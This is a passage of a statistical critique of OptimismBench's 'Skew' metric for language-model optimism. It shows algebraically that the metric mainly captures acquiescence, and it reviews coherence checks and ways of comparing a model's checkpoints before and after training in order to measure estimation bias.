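By this definition, 14 of the 16 models tested were optimistic. Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash had the highest Skew, at +16.6. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) scored below zero. The main analysis left out answers of exactly 50, but including them changed no score by more than 1.3 points. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, Skew varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages.

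Another 15 questions included the probability, such as a graduate program's 25% admission rate. Every model repeated the given rate, so the offset was zero. The discrepancy therefore appears only when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

Two smaller experiments tested how easily the result changes. In the first, Cho and Koshiyama warned OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from about 49.5 to 46. The second was a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, six of the seven had a negative Skew, as low as −69.6. When they rated the significance of opportunities and risks, all seven had a positive Skew, from +16 to +42. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the direction of the bias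 depends on the kind of question.

### What Skew measures

Removing the brackets from the formula gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Skew measures how far a model's probabilities for success and failure together exceed 100%. It doesn't measure optimism, because swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged. A model that answers 60% for success and 50% for failure has a Skew of +10, and so does a model that answers 50% for success and 60% for failure, although the first is more hopeful.

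Cho and Koshiyama's own examples show the problem. Their paper opens with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The Skew is 70 − 85 = −15, which counts as pessimistic under their definition, even though 70% is a high chance of success for a startup. In the appendix, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The Skew is −8, and they describe this response as pessimistic too.

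The formula also makes the warning experiment hard to interpret. A model that followed the warning perfectly might lower every success estimate by 5 points and raise every failure estimate by 5 points, which would leave its Skew unchanged. Cho and Koshiyama compare the 3.6-point fall with GPT-5.4's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias. But the fall was in the mean estimate, not in Skew. If that mean covers both success and failure estimates, the total for a pair fell by about 7 points.

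For recommendations and significance, the two ratings need not add up to 100. One pair of questions is whether a council should approve a bike-lane proposal in its current form, and whether it should postpone the decision for further study. Amending the proposal is a third option, so a model could reasonably rate both at 40, for a Skew of −20. It could also reasonably rate both the opportunities and the risks of a new business at 80, for a Skew of +60. The opposite signs may only mean that models recommend few things and call many things significant. The significance results are also in doubt because the prompt printed in the appendix requests three factors and whether each is positive, negative or neutral, but not a rating from 0 to 100.

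### Separating agreement from hope

A little algebra shows what an inverted pair can reveal. Let t be the true chance of success in percent. Let d be the directional part of the error, which is positive if the model is too hopeful. Let a be acquiescence, the tendency to give a high probability to whatever statement the question contains. Then

P(success) = t + d + a

P(failure) = (100 − t) − d + a.

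Adding the two answers and subtracting 100 gives 2a, so Skew is twice the acquiescence and does not depend on d. Half the difference between the two answers is t − 50 + d, which depends on the direction d but also on the unknown truth t. If two models answer the same questions, t is the same for both, so subtracting one model's half-difference from the other's leaves only the difference in d.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applies the same algebra to personality questionnaires. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", whereas an acquiescent person, who agrees with everything, rates both highly. This kind of response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between 56 models, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people. The biases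 were also fairly stable within one type of test. We would therefore expect acquiescence to produce a stable Skew, so a stable Skew doesn't suggest optimism.

Cho and Koshiyama publish the two components of Skew for six models, as deviations from 50. The last column below is half the difference between the two components.

| Model | P(success) − 50 | P(failure) − 50 | Skew | Half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
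| GPT-5.4-mini | +7.3 | +5.8 | +13.1 | +0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +9.7 | −0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | −3.30 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +5.0 | +1.30 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | −1.9 | +5.6 | +3.8 | −3.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −7.7 | −2.75 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by 20.8 points in Skew but by only 3.5 in half-difference. By the equations, their acquiescence differs by 10.4 points and their hopefulness by 3.5. The models also rank differently on the two measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which the paper classes as optimistic, are slightly less hopeful than Sonnet, which it classes as pessimistic. That gap is a point or less and could easily be noise, since the paper gives no margin of error for half-differences.

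Even the 3.5 points are uncertain, because Cho and Koshiyama give a second pair of components for GPT-5.4-mini in their discussion section, +6.7 and +6.4. These also add up to 13.1, so the Skew is the same, but the half-difference falls to 0.15 and the gap to Sonnet to 2.9. With the individual answers, anyone could check which pair is right and calculate half-differences for all 16 models. On August 2, 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, showed no comments, author reply or linked dataset.

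Cho and Koshiyama partly recognize the problem. They attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to "joint inflation" of both answers rather than to directional optimism, but they still count it among the 14 optimistic models. They also write that Sonnet underestimates opportunities, and they call it nearly accurate about risks because its failure estimates average close to 50%. But nobody knows the true rate for invented scenarios. If the true chance of success averaged 45%, the true chance of failure would average 55%, and Sonnet's average failure estimate of 48.9% would be about 6 points too low.

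The difference between two models' Skew can also be misread as the difference between their estimates. On the health scenarios, Skew was +19.9 for GPT-5.4-mini and −10.2 for Sonnet, and the appendix concludes that the two models' answers about whether someone will keep exercising differ by 30 points. But Skew adds up the differences on two questions, so the average difference per question is 15 points. The same problem affects the paper's comparison of base and chat models, which also uses Skew.

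### Totals that miss 100% without good or bad news

If Skew measures acquiescence, a model's paired answers should also fail to add up to 100% when neither outcome is good or bad, and they do. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, gave three small models pairs of statements such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue", where exactly one had to be true. None of the models answered the pairs consistently, and the discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change from an ordinary paraphrase. When simulated people exchanged opinions about campus claims, paired answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B added up to 118% on average.

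The sign of the measured bias can depend on whether the researcher uses the model's token probabilities or the numbers it writes. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a certain label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100. With token probabilities, they added up to 26 points too few on average, and the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. With written numbers, they added up to 5 points too many. By the OptimismBench definition, the same model would be pessimistic when measured by token probabilities and optimistic when measured by written numbers.

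Acquiescence can be negative, as it seems to be for Sonnet. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a tendency to agree and mostly found a tendency to answer "no", whether "no" meant disagreeing or agreeing. Lopsided use of numbers is a less likely cause. The models in OptimismBench repeated stated rates without error, and in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), the numbers that 19 models gave for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" came closer to adding up to 100 than people's did.

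Two models with the same acquiescence, or tendency to agree with whatever they read, can still differ widely in their political stance. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) presented models with statements about tensions between the United States and China, along with their reversals. After adjusting for acquiescence, the study found that a Qwen model had a clear pro-China stance (−0.73), while a Mistral model with the same acquiescence was close to neutral on average (+0.045).

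The algebra assumes that acquiescence is equally strong on both questions, which may be wrong. In the written answers that Li and colleagues collected, the numbers were 0.9 points too high for plain statements and 4.6 points too high for statements with "not". That imbalance would lower the half-difference by 1.9 points even if the model were perfectly neutral about success. OptimismBench is vulnerable to this because it typically expresses failure as a negation, as in "does not pass". If models differ in how they treat the word "not", that would look like a difference in optimism and could account for much of a 3.5-point gap.

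A researcher could solve this by asking four questions about each event, such as the chances that a student passes, doesn't pass, fails and doesn't fail. The researcher averages the two answers about success (passes and doesn't fail), averages the two about failure (fails and doesn't pass), and takes half the difference between the averages. Each average includes one question with "not", so the effect of the word cancels out if it is equally strong in both.

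A researcher can also combine an inverted pair into one estimate by averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure). For the student with a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, this gives 76%. The result contains t + d but not a, so it removes acquiescence and keeps any directional bias. When Imel and Qi applied this correction at every round of a simulation, it lowered the squared error compared with the average of the two wordings, but at the final round it beat the better wording for only one of the three models.

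### Biased estimates that pass every check

Because d cancels in the sum, a model that is too hopeful on both questions can still be coherent. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who says a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 40% chance of landing tails. These probabilities add up to 100% even though both are wrong.

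Any bias from feedback training could easily be of this kind. Suppose a model has learned from uneven penalties to triple the odds of bad outcomes and divide the odds of good outcomes by three. If a roof repair has a 25% chance of failing and a 75% chance of succeeding, the model will estimate both chances at 50%. The Skew is zero, although both estimates are 25 points off.

Asking more questions can't remove this limit, as a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) turns the theorem into a test for language models. A set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss, exactly when a single probability distribution could have produced them all. That distribution doesn't have to be the right one. Li and colleagues point out that with three possible labels, a system could pass all their checks by giving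 every label a chance of one third, without knowing anything about the text.

Splitting an outcome into parts can still expose some directional biases. Suppose a restaurant has a 10% chance of closing because of its rent and a 10% chance of closing because of a lost license, and only one of these can happen. A bias that triples the odds would raise each 10% estimate to 25% and the 20% estimate for either happening to 43%. The parts would then add up to 50%, so the estimates would be inconsistent by 7 points.

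However, a pull toward 50% can cause the same contradiction. Zhu and Griffiths use a model of human judgment in which people mix a few imagined examples with a prior centered on 50%. If the resulting estimate is 0.8 times the true probability plus 10 points, the two causes of closing get 18% each and the combination gets 26%, which is 10 points less than their sum. An inverted pair can't detect this pull, because it raises one answer by as much as it lowers the other. Zhu and Griffiths found broadly this pattern in four older models from OpenAI and Meta, and the larger models deviated less.

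The probabilities from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, partly fit the same explanation. Li and colleagues found that its separate probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 114% on average. The probabilities were 4.7 points too high for single labels and 4.3 points too low for "one of the other two labels". Both were therefore too close to 50%, whereas a general tendency to agree would have raised both.

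Comparing bad outcomes with good ones would help separate alarm from a pull toward 50%. Suppose the restaurant has two exclusive 10% chances of something good, such as winning an award or receiving a grant. The pull would again produce a contradiction of 10 points. If the model instead divided the odds of good outcomes by three, it would give 3.6% for each and 7.7% for the combination, a contradiction of less than one point. But a model that treated every cause of closing as twice as likely as it is, and adjusted all its other answers to match, would pass both tests.

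### Other coherence checks

A conjunction check uses the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. For example, the chance that a student passes and wins a prize can't exceed the chance that the student passes. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on 50 such items in English, and the models broke the rule in 0 to 10% of cases. A model can satisfy this rule and still overestimate the chance of passing by 20 points.

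The same five models did much worse on graded evidence, where a scenario becomes steadily more or less favorable and the estimate should move with it. On 96 English items, estimates moved the wrong way in 28 to 33% of cases, and the rate reached 47% in one other language. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training corrects simple contradictions more readily than this kind of error. But all five models had already been post-trained, so the results don't show what post-training changed.

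Noise could also explain some of the reversals. If one more piece of evidence should raise the estimate by 3 points, and each answer has a standard deviation of 4 points, two single answers will be in the wrong order about 30% of the time. Averaging several runs for each step would show whether the reversals persist. Even then, the check couldn't detect a model that responds correctly to the evidence but is 15 points too high at every step.

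Related forecasts can contradict each other in a similar way. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%. If a model gives the larger margin a higher probability, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one, or whether it is too high or too low. Forecasts can also be consistent and still biased. A building project must be at least as likely to finish within 12 weeks as within 8, but a model could meet this condition with probabilities that are both far too high.

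A more demanding check uses the law of total probability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models questions such as whether a textile plant will close, given reports from several newspapers and their track records. One newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must be 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4%, or 30.7%. Each model estimated the component probabilities in separate conversations, and Potash compared its direct estimate of the overall chance with the total calculated from those components.

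For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, direct answers and calculated totals differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Potash repeated some questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 had the same average discrepancy, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's persisted. Most of the lasting contradictions varied from question to question, though Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be slightly above its calculated totals and Gemini's slightly below.

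All seven models passed the simpler check that probabilities add up to 100%, typically missing by 2 points or less. Most of the OptimismBench models did much worse. The seven models may have done better because they are newer, but Potash's questions also gave them records to reason from, so they might still be acquiescent on vague scenarios.

| Check | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pair | Acquiescence | Hope or alarm that shifts the two answers equally in opposite directions, or a pull toward 50% |
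| Outcome split into parts | Acquiescence, a pull toward 50%, and some shifts in odds | A consistent but mistaken set of probabilities |
| Conjunction | A combination rated above one of its parts | Estimates that are all too high or all too low |
| Graded evidence | Estimates that move against the evidence | The same error at every step |
| Related thresholds | Forecasts in an impossible order | Forecasts in the right order that are all too hopeful |
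| Total probability | A direct answer that conflicts with its parts | An error that affects the answer and its parts consistently |

Contradictions are still useful for finding unreliable estimates. Within each of Potash's seven models, answers with larger discrepancies tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that forecasters' results on some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with their forecasting performance, while other checks gave little information about it. Attempts to make the forecasters more consistent tended to improve results only on the check they targeted, so a developer could train a model to pass checks on inverted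 pairs without making its estimates more accurate.

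## Comparing a model before and after training

Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint can show which way training moved its estimates, whereas coherence checks can't show which way a model leans. A researcher asks both checkpoints the same questions and averages the differences between their answers to get the training shift. The researcher can do this before outcomes are known, but needs them to tell whether the shift made the estimates better or worse. Attributing the shift to preference training requires checkpoints from immediately before and after that training.

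### How a shift differs from an error

Suppose a base model gives a restaurant a 40% chance of closing within two years and the tuned model gives it 30%. The signed errors of the base and tuned models are −60 and −70 points if the restaurant closes, and +40 and +30 if it survives. The tuned model's error is 10 points lower in both cases, because subtracting one error from the other cancels the outcome. For costs and durations, the difference between the two models' log ratios is ln(tuned estimate/base estimate), whatever the actual cost or duration.

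With luck gone, the remaining uncertainty comes from the models. Training moves some estimates more than others, with an SD of τ, and each checkpoint's answers to a question vary from run to run, with an SD of σ. If each checkpoint answers every question k times, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of s when the number of questions is about

n = 7.84 × (τ² + 2σ²/k) / s²,

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², as in the earlier calculation for signed errors. If τ is 8 points and σ is 12, detecting a shift of 5 points takes about 110 questions with one answer from each checkpoint, or 29 with ten. Detecting a 5-point bias against outcomes took about 660 questions, and extra answers couldn't reduce that number. A 2-point shift would take about 180 questions with ten answers each, compared with more than 4,100 for a 2-point bias.

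The shift doesn't show which checkpoint is closer to the truth. Each row of this table describes a large set of invented questions:

| Result | Base estimate | Tuned estimate | Events that happened | Base error (points) | Tuned error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 40% | 30% | 30% | +10 | 0 |
| New error | 40% | 30% | 40% | 0 | −10 |
| Overcorrection | 40% | 30% | 34% | +6 | −4 |
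| Inherited error | 40% | 40% | 30% | +10 | +10 |

The correction, the new error and the overcorrection all have a shift of −10 points, so telling them apart requires comparing the estimates with the outcomes. The same is true of durations. If the typical estimate falls from 10 weeks to 8, the shift is ln(8/10), or −0.22. This is a correction if the jobs typically take 8 weeks, but if they typically take 12, the average error has grown from −0.18 to −0.41.

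By the earlier formula, distinguishing an event rate of 30% from one of 40% takes about 165 resolved questions. A study can therefore measure the shift on all its questions, including some that won't resolve for years, and use the resolved ones to interpret that shift. The resolved questions have to resemble the others, because training that corrects estimates of repair costs might still worsen estimates of medical risks.

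### Choosing the checkpoints

Comparing different products of one company is the weakest design, because the products may differ in more than size, including their pretraining text and every later stage of training. In OptimismBench, Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a positive Skew, while the larger Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones. The smaller models from OpenAI and Google also scored higher than the larger ones, but Mistral's smaller model scored lower. Size alone can't explain the pattern, since Sonnet scored below Opus despite being smaller. Cho and Koshiyama accept that this comparison isn't causal evidence on its own.

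Base and chat versions of one model share their pretraining, so a difference between them must come from post-training or from the way the researcher questioned them. This design still can't isolate preference training, because SFT usually comes in between. Consider three invented models:

| Base | After SFT | After preference training | Total shift (points) | Shift from preference training (points) |
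|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 30% | −10 | −1 |
| 40% | 48% | 30% | −10 | −18 |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 0 | −10 |

Without the SFT checkpoint, two of these models would look identical, although preference training barely affected one and greatly affected the other. The model with no total shift would seem unaffected, even though preference training lowered its estimates by 10 points.

The SFT checkpoint is also the right one for testing the predictions about uncertainty, because the formula for reward training starts from the model's distribution of answers when that training begins. If SFT has already made the answers less varied, the spread of the base model's answers will predict too large a shift.

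An SFT model may already reflect raters' preferences. Developers can use a reward model to select the training examples, or have an existing assistant write them, and the new model then imitates answers shaped by earlier preference training. A shift during SFT could therefore still come from raters, though not directly from that model's own preference stage.

The strongest design trains several copies of one model and changes only the feedback. Laubrock's training study, which used supervised fine-tuning, is a good template. Every run started from the OLMo 2 7B base model and used the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs added news texts with correct labels, random labels, or labels that called the more formal texts AI-written. Others added the same texts with an unrelated yes-or-no question, or added nothing. Laubrock ran each condition with three random seeds and compared the conditions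 to separate the effect of correct labels from the effects of more exposure to news and to the format.

A study of estimates could train three models from the same SFT checkpoint, using pairs of answers that differ only in the number. The first run would reward the lower number, the second would reward the higher, and the third would reward one of the two at random. If the first two runs moved estimates in opposite directions and the random run didn't move them, this would show that feedback can bias estimates. The size and direction of the effect in commercial models would still depend on what their raters favor.

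| Comparison | What else differs | What a shift can show |
|---|---|---|
| Two products of one company | Size, pretraining text, all later stages | The products give different estimates |
| Base and chat versions | SFT, other reinforcement learning, often the prompt format | Post-training as a whole changed the estimates |
| Checkpoints before and after preference training | Answer length, style and anything else the stage changed | Preference training changed the estimates |
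| Runs that differ only in feedback | The random seed | The feedback changed the estimates |

### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of this kind. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, GPT-4's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of this tenfold increase came from RLHF. It also uses the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, not numbers it wrote.

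Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied the training stages separately. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, to imitate either Alpaca, a set of answers that an OpenAI model had generated, or OpenAssistant, a set that volunteers had written. They measured calibration on predicting the next word of ordinary text, on recalling facts from Wikipedia, and on MMLU. SFT generally made calibration worse, more so with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant, and the harm usually grew with longer training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca did more harm because its examples were less varied.

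They then added RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model and found no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data. This is some evidence that SFT did the damage people tend to attribute to RLHF. But they used GPT-4's rankings of answers instead of human ones, and during RLHF they trained only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. They also found that LoRA protected calibration during SFT, so it may have made RLHF look less harmful too.

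In the newer studies described earlier, post-training often harmed measured calibration, but the results don't establish which stage is responsible. In Jang and colleagues' sampling experiment with OLMo-2, the error grew about as much during DPO as during SFT, so preference training can also harm calibration. None of these results shows whether estimates moved up or down, because all the measures discard the sign of the error.

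### Eleven pairs of base and chat models

OptimismBench reports a signed score, called Skew, and compares eleven base models with their chat versions, the largest such comparison discussed here. The table below adds 100 to each published Skew to give the average sum of a model's probabilities for success and failure. A coherent model's probabilities would add up to 100%.

| Model | Base total | Chat total | Shift (points) |
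|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114.6% | 109.0% | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6% | 78.6% | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4% | 84.5% | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 116.1% | 102.1% | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1% | 99.9% | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.3% | 107.3% | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6% | 118.7% | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101.9% | 121.9% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9% | 112.2% | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 82.5% | 136.0% | +53.5 |
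| Mistral-Small-24B | 108.0% | 105.2% | −2.8 |

The total fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. If a rise and a fall were equally likely for each pair, the chances of these results would be 1 in 32 for Qwen and 1 in 16 for Llama. But models from one family tend to share post-training data and methods, so the nine pairs are closer to two independent observations than to nine. The paper states that post-training "compresses bias" in all five Qwen models, but in its results the totals of the 1.7B and 4B models moved further from 100%. Across the eleven pairs, the total moved closer to 100% in five and further away in six.

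Some base models gave few usable answers. Only 58 to 63% of the base answers were readable for the two Llama-3.1 models, and only 11% for Mistral-Small. Cho and Koshiyama report that the Llama failures were formatting mistakes unrelated to whether the question concerned success or failure. That is reassuring, but the readable answers could still differ from the rest. If 40% of the 70B base model's answers are missing, the worst-case range for the full set's total is 58% to 138%, which includes the chat model's 112%. The true uncertainty is probably much smaller, because the model answered each question ten times and the readable answers can be used to estimate the others. The two Llama-3.2 pairs, which have the largest shifts in the family, don't have this problem.

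These totals measure acquiescence, not hope or alarm. Half of each shift in the total is a shift in acquiescence, so post-training raised the Llama models' answers to any question by about 8 to 20 points on average and lowered the Qwen models' by about 3 to 8. A researcher who asked only about bad outcomes could therefore conclude that training made the Llama models alarmist and the Qwen models reassuring, while asking only about good outcomes would suggest the opposite. Preference training is a doubtful explanation for Gemma 2's shift, the largest in the table, because Cho and Koshiyama describe that model's post-training as imitation of a larger chat model.

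The individual answers would allow a proper test, because the change in the half-difference from the base model to the chat model measures the change in hopefulness. If this change had an SD of 10 points across scenarios, the standard error over the 60 scenarios would be 1.3 points, small enough to detect an average change of about 4 points. The paper doesn't report P(success) and P(failure) separately for any of the eleven pairs. Cho and Koshiyama write that they have released all responses, but the paper's Hugging Face page had no link to them. Anyone with access to the open models could repeat the experiment.

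### Investment forecasts and appetite for risk

One experiment appears to show directly that training made forecasts more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned a small Mistral model to be harmless, helpful and honest. They gave it transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and scored its forecasts of each company's capital spending. The average score was 0.124 before tuning, 0.050 after tuning for harmlessness, and 0.001 after tuning for all three. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that excessive alignment makes forecasts overly cautious and possibly leads to severe underinvestment.

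*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) extends the work from 30 models to 50 and describes the tuning in more detail. This was SFT on 178 questions, each with a good and a bad answer, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. It started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which the paper calls the base model even though it had already been trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows what a small amount of SFT did to an existing assistant, and can't show what preference training does.

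It is also unclear whether the forecasts became pessimistic. The researchers split each transcript into pieces of less than 2,000 words and asked how the company planned to change its capital spending over the next year. "Increase substantially" scored 1 and "increase" scored 0.5, while the corresponding decreases scored −1 and −0.5. Both "no change" and "no information is provided" scored 0. If a quarter of the answers were "increase" and the rest scored 0, the average would be about 0.124. One "increase" in 500 answers, with the rest scoring 0, would give an average of 0.001. After tuning for all three qualities, the score was zero for at least half of the 9,348 transcripts.

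A pessimistic model would have predicted cuts in capital spending, which would have pushed the average below zero. The tuned model may instead have answered "no information" more often, which was probably right for many pieces of a call, since executives don't discuss capital spending throughout. The version tuned only for honesty, which might be expected to give that answer when it lacks information, had an average of 0.009. Reporting the two zero-scoring answers separately would show how much of the fall in the average came from additional "no information" answers.

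Lower scores didn't always mean worse forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether companies with higher scores went on to invest more two quarters later. The relationship was weak for the original model (a t-statistic of 1.7, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance), clearer for the versions tuned for a single quality (2.8 to 4.2), and insignificant for the version tuned for all three qualities. Tuning for one quality therefore seems to have made the scores more informative while lowering their average. It also changed much more than the overall level of the scores, because the original model's scores had almost no correlation (0.02 to 0.07) with those of any tuned version.

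The same paper measures willingness to take risks, which is separate from forecasting. In one task, a model could bet any part of $10 on a gamble with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a 67% chance of losing it. Because the prompt includes the odds, a smaller bet doesn't necessarily reflect a different estimate of them. The original Mistral model bet $5.65 on average, and the version tuned for all three qualities bet $1.05. When it could bet up to $100 or $1,000, the tuned version bet nothing.

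Other tasks gave mixed results. When asked how much it would put into a stock fund instead of government bonds, on a scale from 0 to 10, the original model averaged 5.8. The version tuned for all three qualities averaged 3.5, but tuning for helpfulness alone raised the average to 6.9, and tuning for honesty alone raised it to 6.3. In a choice between six gambles labeled A to F, the version tuned for all three chose B every time, whether it was prompted to love risk, ignore it or avoid it. Strong caution could explain this, but so could a habit of answering "B". The tuning also seems to have damaged the model, whose score on a small test of recognizing sentiment fell from 70% to 17%. A version tuned on 178 neutral questions would have helped to separate the effect of ethical content from that of fine-tuning in general.

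Ouyang and colleagues' main estimate is that a 10% increase in ethics scores reduces risk appetite by 2 to 8%. They ran each task 500 times per model, but the estimate comes from only five tuned models. Mistral changed most, while GPT-4o's ethics scores stayed the same or fell slightly. In the wider set of models, those ranked safer by a commercial leaderboard tended to take fewer risks, but the ranking explained less than 10% of the variation on the two tasks in the main text.

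A tester could ask the model, in separate conversations, how likely the stock fund is to beat the bonds over the next year and how much to invest in the fund. The answers would show whether the tuning had changed the model's estimate or only how much risk it recommends taking.

### Tracing a change from stage to stage

Laubrock compared checkpoints after every stage of post-training, using the same plain prompt each time. Laubrock measured sensitivity (d′), which is zero at chance and negative when a model ranks human and AI texts the wrong way round. On summaries of textbook chapters, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 in the base model to −0.50 after SFT, then changed little, to −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5's d′ fell from +0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and stayed within 0.04 of zero through three more stages.

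A researcher with only the base and final checkpoints could easily have blamed preference training for both declines. But SFT isn't always responsible. On short chat messages, the conversational version of OLMo 3 was still at −0.09 after SFT and fell to −0.30 after DPO. The stage that causes the decline can evidently differ between models and between kinds of text, so researchers shouldn't assume that a trace on one set of questions applies to another.

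The measured effect of post-training depends heavily on the prompt. Laubrock repeated 18 comparisons of base and final models with two other prompts. Placing the question before the text changed the measured effect by 0.30 on average, while the average size of the effect was 0.43. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts. A training shift measured with a single prompt could therefore have the wrong sign, even if both checkpoints receive the same text.

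Laubrock's tests of base rates are more relevant to risk estimates. The prompt stated that 20% of the texts in the study came from an AI, or that 80% did. Under Bayes' rule, raising the stated rate from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or about 2.8, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. In the six base models, the log-odds shifted by only 0.2 to 1.4. After post-training, they shifted by 3.7 to 10.9 in five of the six, so those models went from underusing the stated rate to overusing it. The exception, a version of OLMo 3 trained for extended reasoning, hardly changed.

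Suppose a tuned model moves twice as far as it should in response to a stated base rate, treating 20% as if it were 6% and 80% as if it were 94%. Most serious risks are rare, so its estimates would mostly look reassuring, although it would exaggerate common risks by as much as it understated rare ones. Researchers should therefore measure the shift caused by training separately for questions that state a base rate and questions that don't.

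Written estimates might not behave this way. Laubrock read the answers from token probabilities, which post-training made more extreme in general. The increase was much smaller relative to the spread of a model's answers to different texts. Naming the human share first instead of the AI share also cut the tuned Gemma 3 4B's movement from 10.7 to 5.6. The test compared only base and final models, so it doesn't show which training stage caused the change.

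Training can also shift a model's answers by changing how it uses information, without removing any. Laubrock trained probes (simple classifiers) on models' internal activations, and they separated human from AI texts well even in models whose own answers did not. Probes trained on a base model's activations for the text worked almost as well on the tuned version. For estimates, a researcher could test whether a probe trained on past outcomes still predicts them from the tuned model's activations. If it does, but the written numbers have become worse, training probably changed how the model turns information into an answer.

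### Biases inherited from text

The main alternative explanation for a biased estimate is that the model learned the bias from pretraining text. People write too hopefully about some subjects and too fearfully about others, and a model that predicts their words well will reproduce this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether models' errors resemble people's. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively.

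Spiro then compared the average error of the three models on each subject with that of Metaculus users on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch:

| Subject | Questions before the launch | Models' error (points) | Users' error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | +7.9 | +0.1 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +7.4 | +6.8 |
| Health | 34 | +12.1 | −1.6 |
| Society | 31 | +16.7 | +13.3 |
| Technology | 16 | +24.9 | +25.0 |

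The correlation is 0.87, which Spiro describes as suggestive evidence that the models inherited human biases from their training data. With only five subject areas, however, it just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). Without the 16 technology questions, the correlation across the other four areas falls to about 0.55.

Shared luck could produce part of the match. If unusually few of the technology questions happened to resolve as yes, models and people would both appear to have overestimated them. The same problem affects the study's main finding, that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Two forecasters who always say 30% about events that happen 30% of the time are unbiased, but their errors are perfectly correlated, because both are 30 points too high when the event doesn't happen and 70 points too low when it does. A researcher can remove the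 effect of outcome luck by subtracting one forecast from the other instead of correlating their errors.

All three models had already gone through post-training, and Spiro lists RLHF among the possible reasons for their similarity. Even if the models' errors resemble human errors, RLHF could still be a cause, since human raters probably share many biases with the people who write on the internet. If raters find optimistic forecasts about technology sensible, preference training could create the same pattern as pretraining.

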